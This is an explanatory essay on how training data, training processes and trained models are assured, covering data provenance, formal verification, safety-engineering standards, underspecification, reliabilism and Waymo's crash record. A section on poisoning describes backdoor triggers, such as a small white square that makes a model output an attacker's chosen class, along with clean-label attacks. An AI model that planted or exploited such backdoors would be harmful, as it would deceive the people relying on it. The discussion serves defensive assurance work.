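# Trustworthy training data and trustworthy trained models: how each is assured, and how the two kinds of assurance combine

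## What it means to trust data, a training process and a trained model

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples that developers collect, instead of developers writing the rules themselves. Such programs now help to read medical images, screen job applicants and write other software. Someone deciding whether to rely on one can examine the data and training that produced it, or the behaviour of the finished program. Specialists disagree about how much assurance each can provide. Their disagreement is easier to follow if two claims are kept separate, because a person can accept either and reject the other. The first is that a system needs trustworthy data to be trustworthy, and the second is that trustworthy data would be enough to make it so.

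### From data to weights

Apertus, a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is a convenient example because the project publishes almost everything about it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process. The first version was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Pretraining is the large opening stage of training on broad data, and a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The learning algorithm then measures the error in this prediction and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion more for the larger, with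 images and audio added to the data.

Post-training then turned a model that continues text into one that answers requests. The team trained it on worked examples of good answers, rewarded it for answers that a program could check, and showed it pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. The team also trained the smaller model further to follow a charter, a public document stating how Apertus models ought to behave. Each finished model is a file of numbers, about 8 billion in the smaller model and 70 billion in the larger.

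A reviewer can find the lines of code that determine how a payroll program treats an employee with two jobs, but a neural network has no such lines. The training data serve as part of its specification, and the result is stored in weights that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read. Publishing everything does not solve this problem. The Apertus developers set out what they want in a charter, but only tests reveal how far the models follow it. When the models turned out weaker than their open rivals at reading text in images, Xu and colleagues had all the data, code and weights but still had to infer the cause, and they named the coarse way the models encode pictures as the "likely reason".

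Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, have tried to recover a readable account of a network from its weights. A recent and hopeful paper, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Even if it holds up, a reviewer who knows what each neuron responds to has something closer to a parts list than a specification. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic, which long sought to explain fully how networks work, has moved much of its effort to research that can help safety within about 18 months.

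### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude that people take towards a thing, and a thing is trustworthy if it deserves trust for some stated purpose. Either can exist without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a form of unearned trust called "automation bias", the tendency to accept what an AI system produces without enough scrutiny. People can also trust a system too little. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, warns that organisations without good evidence may adopt a useful system too late as well as too early.

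Whether to trust data, a training process or a trained model depends as much on the stated purpose as on the thing itself. Dstl points out that a flawless collection of cat photographs is of little use for teaching a car to read road signs.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated property of data, a process or a system, though they do not guarantee that property. It should include a serious attempt to make the system fail, and Dstl advises that an evaluator who finds no unfavourable evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Validation, one part of assurance, checks whether the finished system meets its users' needs. A system can match its written specification perfectly and still fail validation if the specification does not reflect those needs.

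### Four properties of data

People who call data "good" or "trusted" may mean any of four things. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it along the way. Integrity means that nobody has altered it since a recorded time. Quality means that it is correct and representative of the task. Lawfulness means that the applicable licences, copyright law and privacy law permit the intended use.

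Suppose a firm wants to train a model to read road signs for cars, using a folder of 1,000 photographs of signs, each labeled with the sign's name. On the day the folder arrives, the firm publishes a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from the files. If anyone changes the files, the fingerprint will no longer match. Here are four versions of the folder, each with exactly one of the four properties.

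- A log gives the photographer, place and date of every picture and lists every edit, including several that an employee made after the firm published the fingerprint. Many labels are wrong, and the photographers never agreed to the use.
- The files match the fingerprint exactly. They came from an anonymous account that had copied them without permission, and a third of the stop signs carry the label "speed limit".
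- The labels are right, and the pictures cover the roads, seasons and light in which the cars will drive. Nobody knows who took them, someone has corrected labels since the fingerprint, and a notice on each picture forbids commercial use.
- The photographers released their pictures for any use whatever. No record of who they were survives, the files have changed since the fingerprint, and every picture shows the same street in July.

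In the last case, the firm is within its rights but could not prove it. This is common, because showing that data was used lawfully usually requires knowing where it came from. The Apertus team excluded web pages whose owners had told crawlers to stay away, even if the owners did so after the crawl, and this required the address of the original page. Xu and colleagues reported that the check was not technically possible for some image collections, which had kept only the address of the service that hosted each picture.

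The project's rule for admitting new text kept the questions separate. A source first had to be public and pass a review of licence and provenance. It was then tested in a small trial run, where it replaced 30% of the data in the closing phase of training. The resulting model had to do better on a standard set of tests, so a source could pass the review and still be rejected.

Integrity, more than the other properties, guarantees less than its name suggests. If someone corrupts the data before its fingerprint is taken, the fingerprint can only show whether the corrupted data has changed since.

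### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Some poisoning just makes a model perform worse. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular condition, called the trigger, which makes it do what the attacker chose.

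The trigger can be as simple as a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) put this square in the bottom-right corner of some training images and changed their labels to one fixed class, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. It then tested each model both on untouched images and on images with the square, to see whether the model had learned to assign that class to any image with the square while staying accurate on ordinary images.

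The attacker wants the model f to return the right answer y for an ordinary input x, and the attacker's chosen answer t for an input x′ that carries the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a successful attack as one that meets both conditions, f(x) = y and f(x′) = t. The first condition lets the model pass ordinary tests.

In the road-sign folder, a poisoner might add the square to fifty stop signs and relabel them as speed limits. Someone who compared the pictures with their labels could catch that. But NIST also lists "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, so a check for wrong labels can miss the attack. An attacker who controls the training code or the weights can also install a backdoor without changing any example in the folder.

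### Who may be untrusted

Three parties matter here, and a safeguard against one of them may be useless against another.

If the supplier of the training examples is the only untrusted party, an honest trainer can inspect the examples, drop a doubtful source and train again. But trainers rarely inspect everything. For image and audio content, for example, the Apertus project relied mostly on the filtering that the datasets' publishers had already applied.

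The trainer runs the learning algorithm and hands over the weights. NIST notes that attacks through the code are a particular concern when a customer outsources training to a more powerful organisation. If the trainer is suspect, vetting the dataset gives little assurance by itself, because the trainer may have added to the data, skipped parts of it or edited the weights afterwards. A model may also have more than one trainer, since different developers may carry out pretraining and post-training.

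The verifier checks the trainer's claims. It may have white-box access, to the weights and the model's internal activity, or black-box access, to outputs only. Trainers may fear that a verifier will leak their data or methods, and the public may wonder whether the verifier is competent or independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, but says that doing so makes independent study harder.

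Even when verifiers can download a model, they often have little information about its training data and may be unable to examine it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 language-model entries on what their developers disclosed about pretraining. Of the 27 whose weights anyone can download but whose training outsiders cannot reproduce, 23 met the study's standard for disclosing the amount of data, five for disclosing how the developer acquired it, and one for naming public datasets. The 14 fully open entries all gave enough information to replicate the data, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject area.

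One organisation can also fill all three roles. A company that generates its own training data, trains a model on them and publishes its own test results asks the public to trust it in each role.

### What there is to prove: D, M ⊨ P

Jeannette Wing (2021), a computer scientist at Columbia University, put the difference between ordinary programs and learned models into one line of notation in her article *Trustworthy AI*. She starts from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program has some property. The question there is whether

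M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the program and P the property, for instance that the program never deadlocks, meaning that its parts never end up waiting for one another for ever. A proof covers every possible run, whereas a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. Where the program depends on its surroundings, engineers state their assumptions about those too and write E, M ⊨ P. For the software that drives a printer, E might be a model of the operating system.

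For a learned model Wing proposes

D, M ⊨ P

where M is now the trained model, P is a property such as safety, robustness or fairness, and D is the data. P changes character, because it often concerns probabilities and continuous quantities. Some desirable properties, transparency among them, may resist formal statement altogether, and then there is nothing for a proof to establish. But Wing thinks the data are perhaps the more significant difference, and her point in writing D down is to force the assumptions about them into the open.

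D has two parts. Available data are those the developer has and uses to train and test the model. Unseen data are those the model is built to handle in use. For the firm with the road-sign folder, the available data are its 1,000 pictures, and the unseen data are whatever the cars' cameras will record next winter. A traditional proof covers all inputs, but no learned model works on all possible data, so any claim about one must specify the kinds of data it covers. Wing gives the example of a recruiting tool that should be fair to future applicants as well as to the people in its training set. Proving that requires a formal definition of which future populations count as similar.

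Wing notices a circularity here. Nobody has the unseen data, so any specification of them rests on assumptions, which are likely to be the same ones used to build the model. If the firm believes that signs look like the ones in its folder, it will train on the folder and then specify the unseen data as "pictures like these". Snow-covered signs are missing from both, so the proof succeeds without covering them. Wing suggests two directions for research. The firm could check its description of the unseen data separately, for example with statistical tests of whether the description fits. Or it could start with a description small enough for a person to inspect, and then refine it step by step, changing D, M or P as problems appear. Both approaches still require some assumptions.

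An adversary makes the circle worse, because they can choose an input that the specification left out. NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control over inputs at the time of use as well as over training, since someone has to present the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a white square in the corner of the image, and D describes only ordinary road scenes without such squares. A flawless proof could then establish D, M ⊨ P for a backdoored sign reader that still gives the attacker's chosen output when the square appears.

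There are three competing views on what to do about this. The first is that trust must start with the data and the training, because tests may never reveal the flaws that bad data puts into a model. The second is that the finished system should be judged by its behaviour, because good data can still produce a bad model and people use the model. The third is that both kinds of evidence belong in one argument, called an assurance case, which Dstl describes as the usual practice for traditional systems.

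## The view that trust must start with the data and the training

Some of the clearest statements of this view come from people who work on safety-critical software, such as the programs that help fly aircraft. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that training data do for a learned model what detailed written requirements do for ordinary software. By this reasoning, developers who cannot vouch for their data cannot vouch for the model, just as they could not vouch for an ordinary program without vouching for its requirements.

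### Training data as requirements

Engineers traditionally develop safety-related software by starting from what the whole system must do and working downwards. They write high-level requirements for what the design must achieve, then low-level requirements for how programmers must achieve it, often in pseudo-code or formulas that leave little to interpretation.

Standards for this work differ between aviation, railways and cars, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, found the same few ideas in all of them. These are known as the "4+1" principles:

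- P1: define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards in the whole system.
- P2: preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail.
- P3: make sure the software satisfies them.
- P4: identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.
- P4+1: establish as much confidence in all this as the software's contribution to risk demands. The odd number marks a principle that cuts across the other four.

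An accident at Warsaw in 1993 shows how a project can break P2 even when the software works as specified. An Airbus A320's spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air, so the software had to detect when the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified terms, it released the spoilers if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the thrust reversers based on the weight alone. Lufthansa Flight 2904 touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway. One landing gear carried no weight, and the wheel on the other slid over the water without reaching 72 knots. The software therefore held back the spoilers and reversers, the aircraft hit an embankment beyond the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The rule against deploying them in the air was sound, but the detailed requirements derived from it no longer matched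 its intent.

Banks and Ashmore think that current practice can arguably meet only P1 and P4+1 for machine learning. Engineers cannot write the model's exact behaviour into low-level requirements (P2), fully verify it (P3), or predict it well enough to find the hazards (P4). It is puzzling that they include P4+1, since it requires confidence that the other principles hold. They may mean only that engineers can still decide how much confidence a system needs. They add that monitors and backup controls around the model could help, but might cancel the benefits of using machine learning.

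Their argument focuses on the step from high-level to low-level requirements. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data, combined with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. The data therefore contain the detail that would otherwise be in the low-level requirements, and Banks and Ashmore call them "an abstract form" of those requirements. So anyone who argues that the model behaves correctly must show how the data capture the high-level requirements. The lack of written detail is expected, because if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, Banks and Ashmore say, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related system.

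*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), among others, have adopted the idea. But a requirement covers every case within its scope, whereas an example covers only one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for car electronics, calls a training set used in place of a specification "necessarily incomplete" and asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. As a partial remedy, it suggests writing requirements for the data and checking the data against them. The firm with the road-sign folder could demand pictures of every sign type in rain, snow and darkness, and then count what it has. The learning algorithm would still have to supply the rule for new pictures, so the view needs a premise about training as well as one about data.

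### Nine areas of confidence, and an aircraft that must know it has landed

Banks and Ashmore start from DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software. Under it, reviewers check that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the program, can be verified, conform to standards, are traceable and are algorithmically correct. Some of these checks are hard to apply to a set of examples, so Banks and Ashmore recast them as nine areas, D1 to D9, in which developers need confidence in their training data.

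They illustrate the areas with a fictional unmanned aircraft that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, a task much like the one the Airbus software got wrong. The usual switch, which registers weight on the wheels, would not work on such ground. The designers instead feed vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter and airspeed into a neural network, which classifies the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The training data starts with recordings of a suitable light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various conditions. Because such flights are expensive and few pilots would land with deliberately broken instruments, a generative tool expands the recordings into a larger training set.

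- D1, the data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements. This is straightforward for recorded landings, apart from unusual ones that need a closer look. For synthetic landings, someone must understand both the aircraft and the tool that generated them.
- D2, the data do not contain bias. The test flights will sample only some of the weather the aircraft may meet, and the generative tool can amplify the gap.
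- D3, the data are sufficient. Variety matters as well as quantity. If the team could not record landings in certain conditions, the operator may have to keep the aircraft out of them until it has more data.
- D4, the data are syntactically and semantically correct. Simple tools can check formats and ranges. Checking meaning is harder, and includes looking for poisoned examples and comparing synthetic data with what one would expect in the real world.
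- D5, the data address both normal and abnormal conditions. One sensor in four might reasonably fail, so the set should include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing. Banks and Ashmore consider three simultaneous failures too unlikely to include.
- D6, the data are self-consistent. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, stray reflections may make the altimeter read high while the accelerometers barely move. The readings resemble flight but the label says "landing". If the data contain many such cases, the designers may need to add another sensor.
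- D7, the data conform to standards.
- D8, the data are compatible with the target computer.
- D9, the data are verifiable.

The paper does not work through the last three, which Banks and Ashmore regard as unchanged from traditional software. They qualify this for D9, because a model learns general behaviour that may be impossible to verify directly.

Two details complicate the view. Banks and Ashmore say that bias is difficult to detect in the data and point to methods that look for it in the trained algorithm, so one of their nine grounds for trusting the data depends partly on examining the model. They also leave provenance out of these grounds, classing the data's source, control and auditability as "meta-considerations", which add to confidence in the design but don't directly concern performance.

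Banks and Ashmore describe the nine areas as necessary but not sufficient. They infer necessity from the fact that each traditional check has at least one corresponding area. The inference is weak, because this correspondence shows only that they left no traditional check out. A better reason is that the landing system could plausibly fail through a gap in any of the areas they work through.

### The same data, another system

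Banks and Ashmore set the learning algorithm aside because engineers can write requirements for it and check its code as they would for any other program. But an algorithm can be coded correctly and still be a poor choice for the task. The University of York's *Sufficiency of the learning process* therefore sets a separate objective, that the learning approach should suit the safety requirements, and notes that the type of model and its parameters can affect whether the system meets them. Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) likewise proposes new process requirements for faults in the training procedure as well as for the data.

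Experiments support the premise. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. They varied the optimizer, the rule that turns each error into a change of weights. Networks trained with an optimizer called Shampoo remembered the earlier versions better than networks trained with two common alternatives. The Shampoo networks also stored what they had learned more compactly, even when all the networks started from the same weights. The networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe these demonstrations as closer to thought experiments than to a method.

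The training objective also matters. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) taught a much larger model, with 11 billion parameters, to navigate streets from text descriptions using compass directions such as "north", then tested it with relative directions such as "left". Before this extra training, the model chose the right step 80.8% of the time with relative directions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, raised this to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, cut it to 1.3%. An arithmetic card game showed the same pattern with smaller changes. When the rule for face cards changed, success rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

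The two methods did not use quite the same data, because in reinforcement learning the model also learns from its own attempts. Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model somewhat before reinforcement learning, to stabilise the format of its answers. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT* (2026) attributes the gap in generalisation largely to the data, and proposes to close it by filtering the examples used for fine-tuning. If that is right, some of the apparent effect of the training method is due to the examples the model learned from.

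Even a change that nobody would call a design decision can matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe training as a search through a set F of possible models for one with a low average error on the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Here f is a model, X an input, Y its correct label, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's answer is from that label. Often many models in F have almost the same low error. D'Amour and colleagues call this group F*, and they call a training process "underspecified" if it can return any member of the group. A test on fresh data from P cannot distinguish between the models in F*, even if some would handle unfamiliar conditions much better than others.

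To detect the problem, they retrained models with the same data and design but different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a run's arbitrary choices, such as the model's starting weights. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests for particular weaknesses. The team found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Two sign readers trained on the same folder could score the same on ordinary pictures but differ on foggy ones.

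The effect may be weaker in large language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the measure is an average, and agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so the result offers limited reassurance about rare behaviour.

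These results support the premise about training but weaken the comparison with requirements. Written requirements state what every program must do, even though different programs can satisfy them. A dataset leaves much of a model's behavior unspecified, and training determines the rest, sometimes by chance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore suggests treating the model's structure and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for the model and its training) as detailed requirements too.

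### The lifecycle and the chain of trust

If both data and training need assurance, developers need to know what to require of each. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide machine learning development into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Developers may repeat these stages several times, for instance by collecting more data when a model fails a check.

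They ask four things of data. It should be relevant to the intended use, so data on German road signs is unsuitable for a car on British roads. It should be complete, covering the range of inputs and combinations of features that matter. It should be balanced, with no class or feature having far too few examples. It should also be accurate, and this applies to the labels, the sensors and the software that processes the data.

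Completeness involves several problems. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish three overlapping sets of inputs that a model can accept: O, the inputs expected in normal operation; F, those that may arise from failures elsewhere in the system; and A, those that an adversary may supply. A fly on a camera lens belongs in O and a cracked lens in F. A white square that triggers a backdoor would belong in A. The survey lists measuring completeness over O and over A as open challenges, so a developer can try to make the data complete without being able to show that they are.

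A learned model should perform well on measures relevant to its use and be robust to inputs that differ from the training data. Ashmore and colleagues also want models to be reusable in other systems and interpretable enough for people to analyse their outputs. Hyperparameters strongly affect performance, but the survey found no clear consensus on how to tune them, and companies often keep them secret. A developer who builds on an existing model can inherit its faults. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on 1,000 carefully checked pictures has vetted only the last part of the model's training.

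Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, describe the dependence between stages as a "chain of trust". Their 2020 survey, *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divides the chain into data-centric stages (collection, preparation and feature extraction, which selects the measurements a model will use) and model-centric stages (training, testing and use). Decisions at one stage affect later ones. For example, careless data preparation can lead to biased results. For each half of the chain, the survey reviews methods for fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security. Auditability shows most clearly why early records matter, because if a lender's model turns out to be biased, an audit trail can help establish whether the bias was in the raw data or was introduced during preparation.

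Toreini and colleagues draw the chain of trust as a cycle, in which trust does not flow only from the data to the finished system. Developers retrain systems on new data, and a visible failure in use can damage trust in every stage of later systems. Users may also not notice improvements to the data until they see better results. The chain therefore gives reasons to examine the early stages, but it does not justify ignoring how the finished system performs in use.

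Regulators share this concern about data. The AI assurance framework from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes controls on data collection, selection, labelling and quality, along with robustness testing and monitoring. In the United States, *AI Data Security*, which CISA issued jointly with the NSA, the FBI and international partners, treats data security as critical to the accuracy and trustworthiness of AI outcomes.

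### The objection from origins

A sceptic can reply that a thing's origin does not determine its quality. A correct proof stays correct even if a liar wrote it, and an honest photographer can mislabel a stop sign. The point is especially strong for trained models, because two identical files of weights, run in the same way, will behave alike even if one came from an audited laboratory and the other from a criminal.

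That is true, but the history can still be useful evidence. People rely on origins when they cannot observe the property they care about. If the firm could tell from the weights whether a model contained a backdoor, it could ignore where the training data came from. Ashmore and colleagues argue that because detecting backdoors in data remains an open challenge, developers should get existing datasets from trustworthy sources and protect them in transit. Hawkins and colleagues similarly judge the trustworthiness of safety evidence by the rigour of the process that produced it, including the independence and competence of the people involved.

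Some invented numbers show how much the origin of data can matter. Suppose that 1 in 100 models trained on anonymous data has a backdoor, against 1 in 10,000 trained on data from a well-documented supplier. Suppose also that the firm's tests catch one backdoor in ten and never raise a false alarm. After a clean test, the chance of a backdoor is about 0.9% for the anonymous data and 0.009% for the documented data. Both figures have barely changed, so the risk is still a hundred times higher for the anonymous data. But if the tests caught 999 backdoors in every 1,000, a clean result would reduce that risk to about 1 in 100,000. The model trained on anonymous data would then be safer than an untested one trained on the documented data.

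The reply would therefore become weaker as people got better at examining the finished model. It also depends on reliable information about the model's origins. Toreini and colleagues observe that when an algorithm is a black box, people can judge its integrity only indirectly, through the organisation that develops or uses it. They add that this kind of trust is hard to justify, given the record of data breaches and misuse.

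### What the "only if" claim says

In its shortest form, the view holds that a system is trustworthy only if its data and training are trustworthy:

trustworthy system ⇒ trustworthy data and trustworthy training.

Trustworthy data and training are necessary for the claim that a system is trustworthy, but they are not sufficient, because the system may still be unfit for its purpose. Banks and Ashmore make this explicit by calling their nine areas "a bare minimum" for any assurance claim about the requirements of a learned system.

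The sentence can still mean two things. It may mean that flawed data or training can never produce a system that behaves well, which a single good model trained on a flawed dataset would refute. Or it may mean that nobody has adequate grounds to rely on a system without adequate grounds to trust its data and training. The arguments from safety engineering support the second reading, since they concern what a developer must show before anyone relies on the system. On that reading, a model trained on unknown data might be excellent, but its users would not be entitled to assume so.

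Under P4+1, the confidence required rises with the risk, so a few wrong labels might be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that reads road signs for a car.

Even the claim about justification is demanding. Outsiders often know little about the training data of the language models they can download. Someone who holds the view strictly must say that outsiders lack sufficient grounds to rely on such models for high-stakes use, however well the models perform in tests.

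## The view that a finished system should be judged by its behaviour

People who judge systems by their behaviour think a good enough record can justify relying on a model of unknown origin, and their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients also rely on surgeons with good results without checking how they were trained.

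### Results before explanations

In medicine, too, plausible theories have done harm until somebody tested them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that this was false. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Its investigators stopped it early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the other participants. A good explanation of why a treatment should work does not guarantee that it will, and a good account of a model's training data likewise does not guarantee that the model will behave well.

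Some philosophers have applied this reasoning to medical AI. They argue that if a black-box system diagnoses more accurately than an interpretable one, insisting on the interpretable one leads to more deaths and may amount to a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when they are less accurate, which gives designers a reason to build them. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

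That debate is about explanations, and its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the origins of data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma, and someone had to know how the records came about to see the problem.

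The comparison with drugs has a similar gap. A clinical trial is evidence about next year's pills only if the manufacturer keeps making the same pill, which is one reason regulators inspect factories as well as trial results. Sameness is easier to check for models, because a fingerprint can confirm that the weights in use are the same ones whose behaviour was recorded.

### Reliabilism

The philosophical theory closest to this view is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, illustrates it with an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely, but otherwise today's good cup was just luck.

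Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that it is:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world;
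- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable but does not require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek do require this, so a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must have reasons to think the procedure works. In their example, a simulation of segregation takes its starting distribution from a faulty random-number generator, so nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. They call the sequence of dependencies a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

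Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and moves it further from judging by results alone. He describes reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, "not merely a matter of track record". The indicators of that tendency include sound practices for collecting, curating and storing data.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently learned some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in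 their method connected it to the shape of a face. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by carefully choosing the input data and settings.

Durán denies that users must see inside an algorithm, but he expects someone to know how it was built. Judging a system only by its behaviour is a more radical position than his, and it needs actual records to support it.

### A record on the road

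One of the most detailed records belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were involved in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

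The comparison took considerable work because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Waymo must report to the federal road-safety agency any crash in which someone alleges an injury. Human drivers often don't report their crashes, and the agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo did not adjust the human rate for serious injuries.

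Waymo also drew the crash rates for human drivers from the counties where it operates, kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because two human drivers who collide produce one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would therefore make the fleet look much worse than it is. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles.

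In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison from crash reports filed between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off or there was no real crash. Of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate for all police-reportable crashes and 81% below it for injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

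The agreement on injury crashes is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver in those places. It is much weaker evidence about their safety in snow, which those cities rarely get, or on freeways, which Waymo left out for lack of miles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive ones. Most of the results combine every version of the software since the service began. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough beforehand, using a safety case (an assurance case about safety) rather than this record.

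Judging a system by its behaviour still involves some provenance. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes, and the law did not oblige companies to report their miles. Waymo published its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors did not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

### How many tests without a failure

Most systems have no record on this scale, and a developer has to test them before release. Suppose each test is a random draw from the situations the system will meet in use, and the system fails each one independently with probability q. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

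(1 − q)ⁿ.

The developer wants to show that q is below some limit p. If q were actually p or more, the chance of passing every test would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly less than e^(−pn). To keep that chance at or below α, the developer needs

e^(−pn) ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and ln(20) is nearly 3. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the firm with the road-sign reader therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence.

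The 95% means that a reader with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a reader that has passed is good is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many of the readers tested are bad.

A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. The rule is also hard on good systems. A sign reader that fails once in 20,000 pictures is twice as good as the firm requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a mistake. The firm could instead accept that some failures will occur and estimate their rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of tests for an estimate within a margin d as

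n ≥ (z/d)² p̂,

where p̂ is the expected failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected rate of 1 in 20,000 and a margin of the same size, the firm would need about 77,000 tests. It would see only about four failures in them, so even that figure is approximate.

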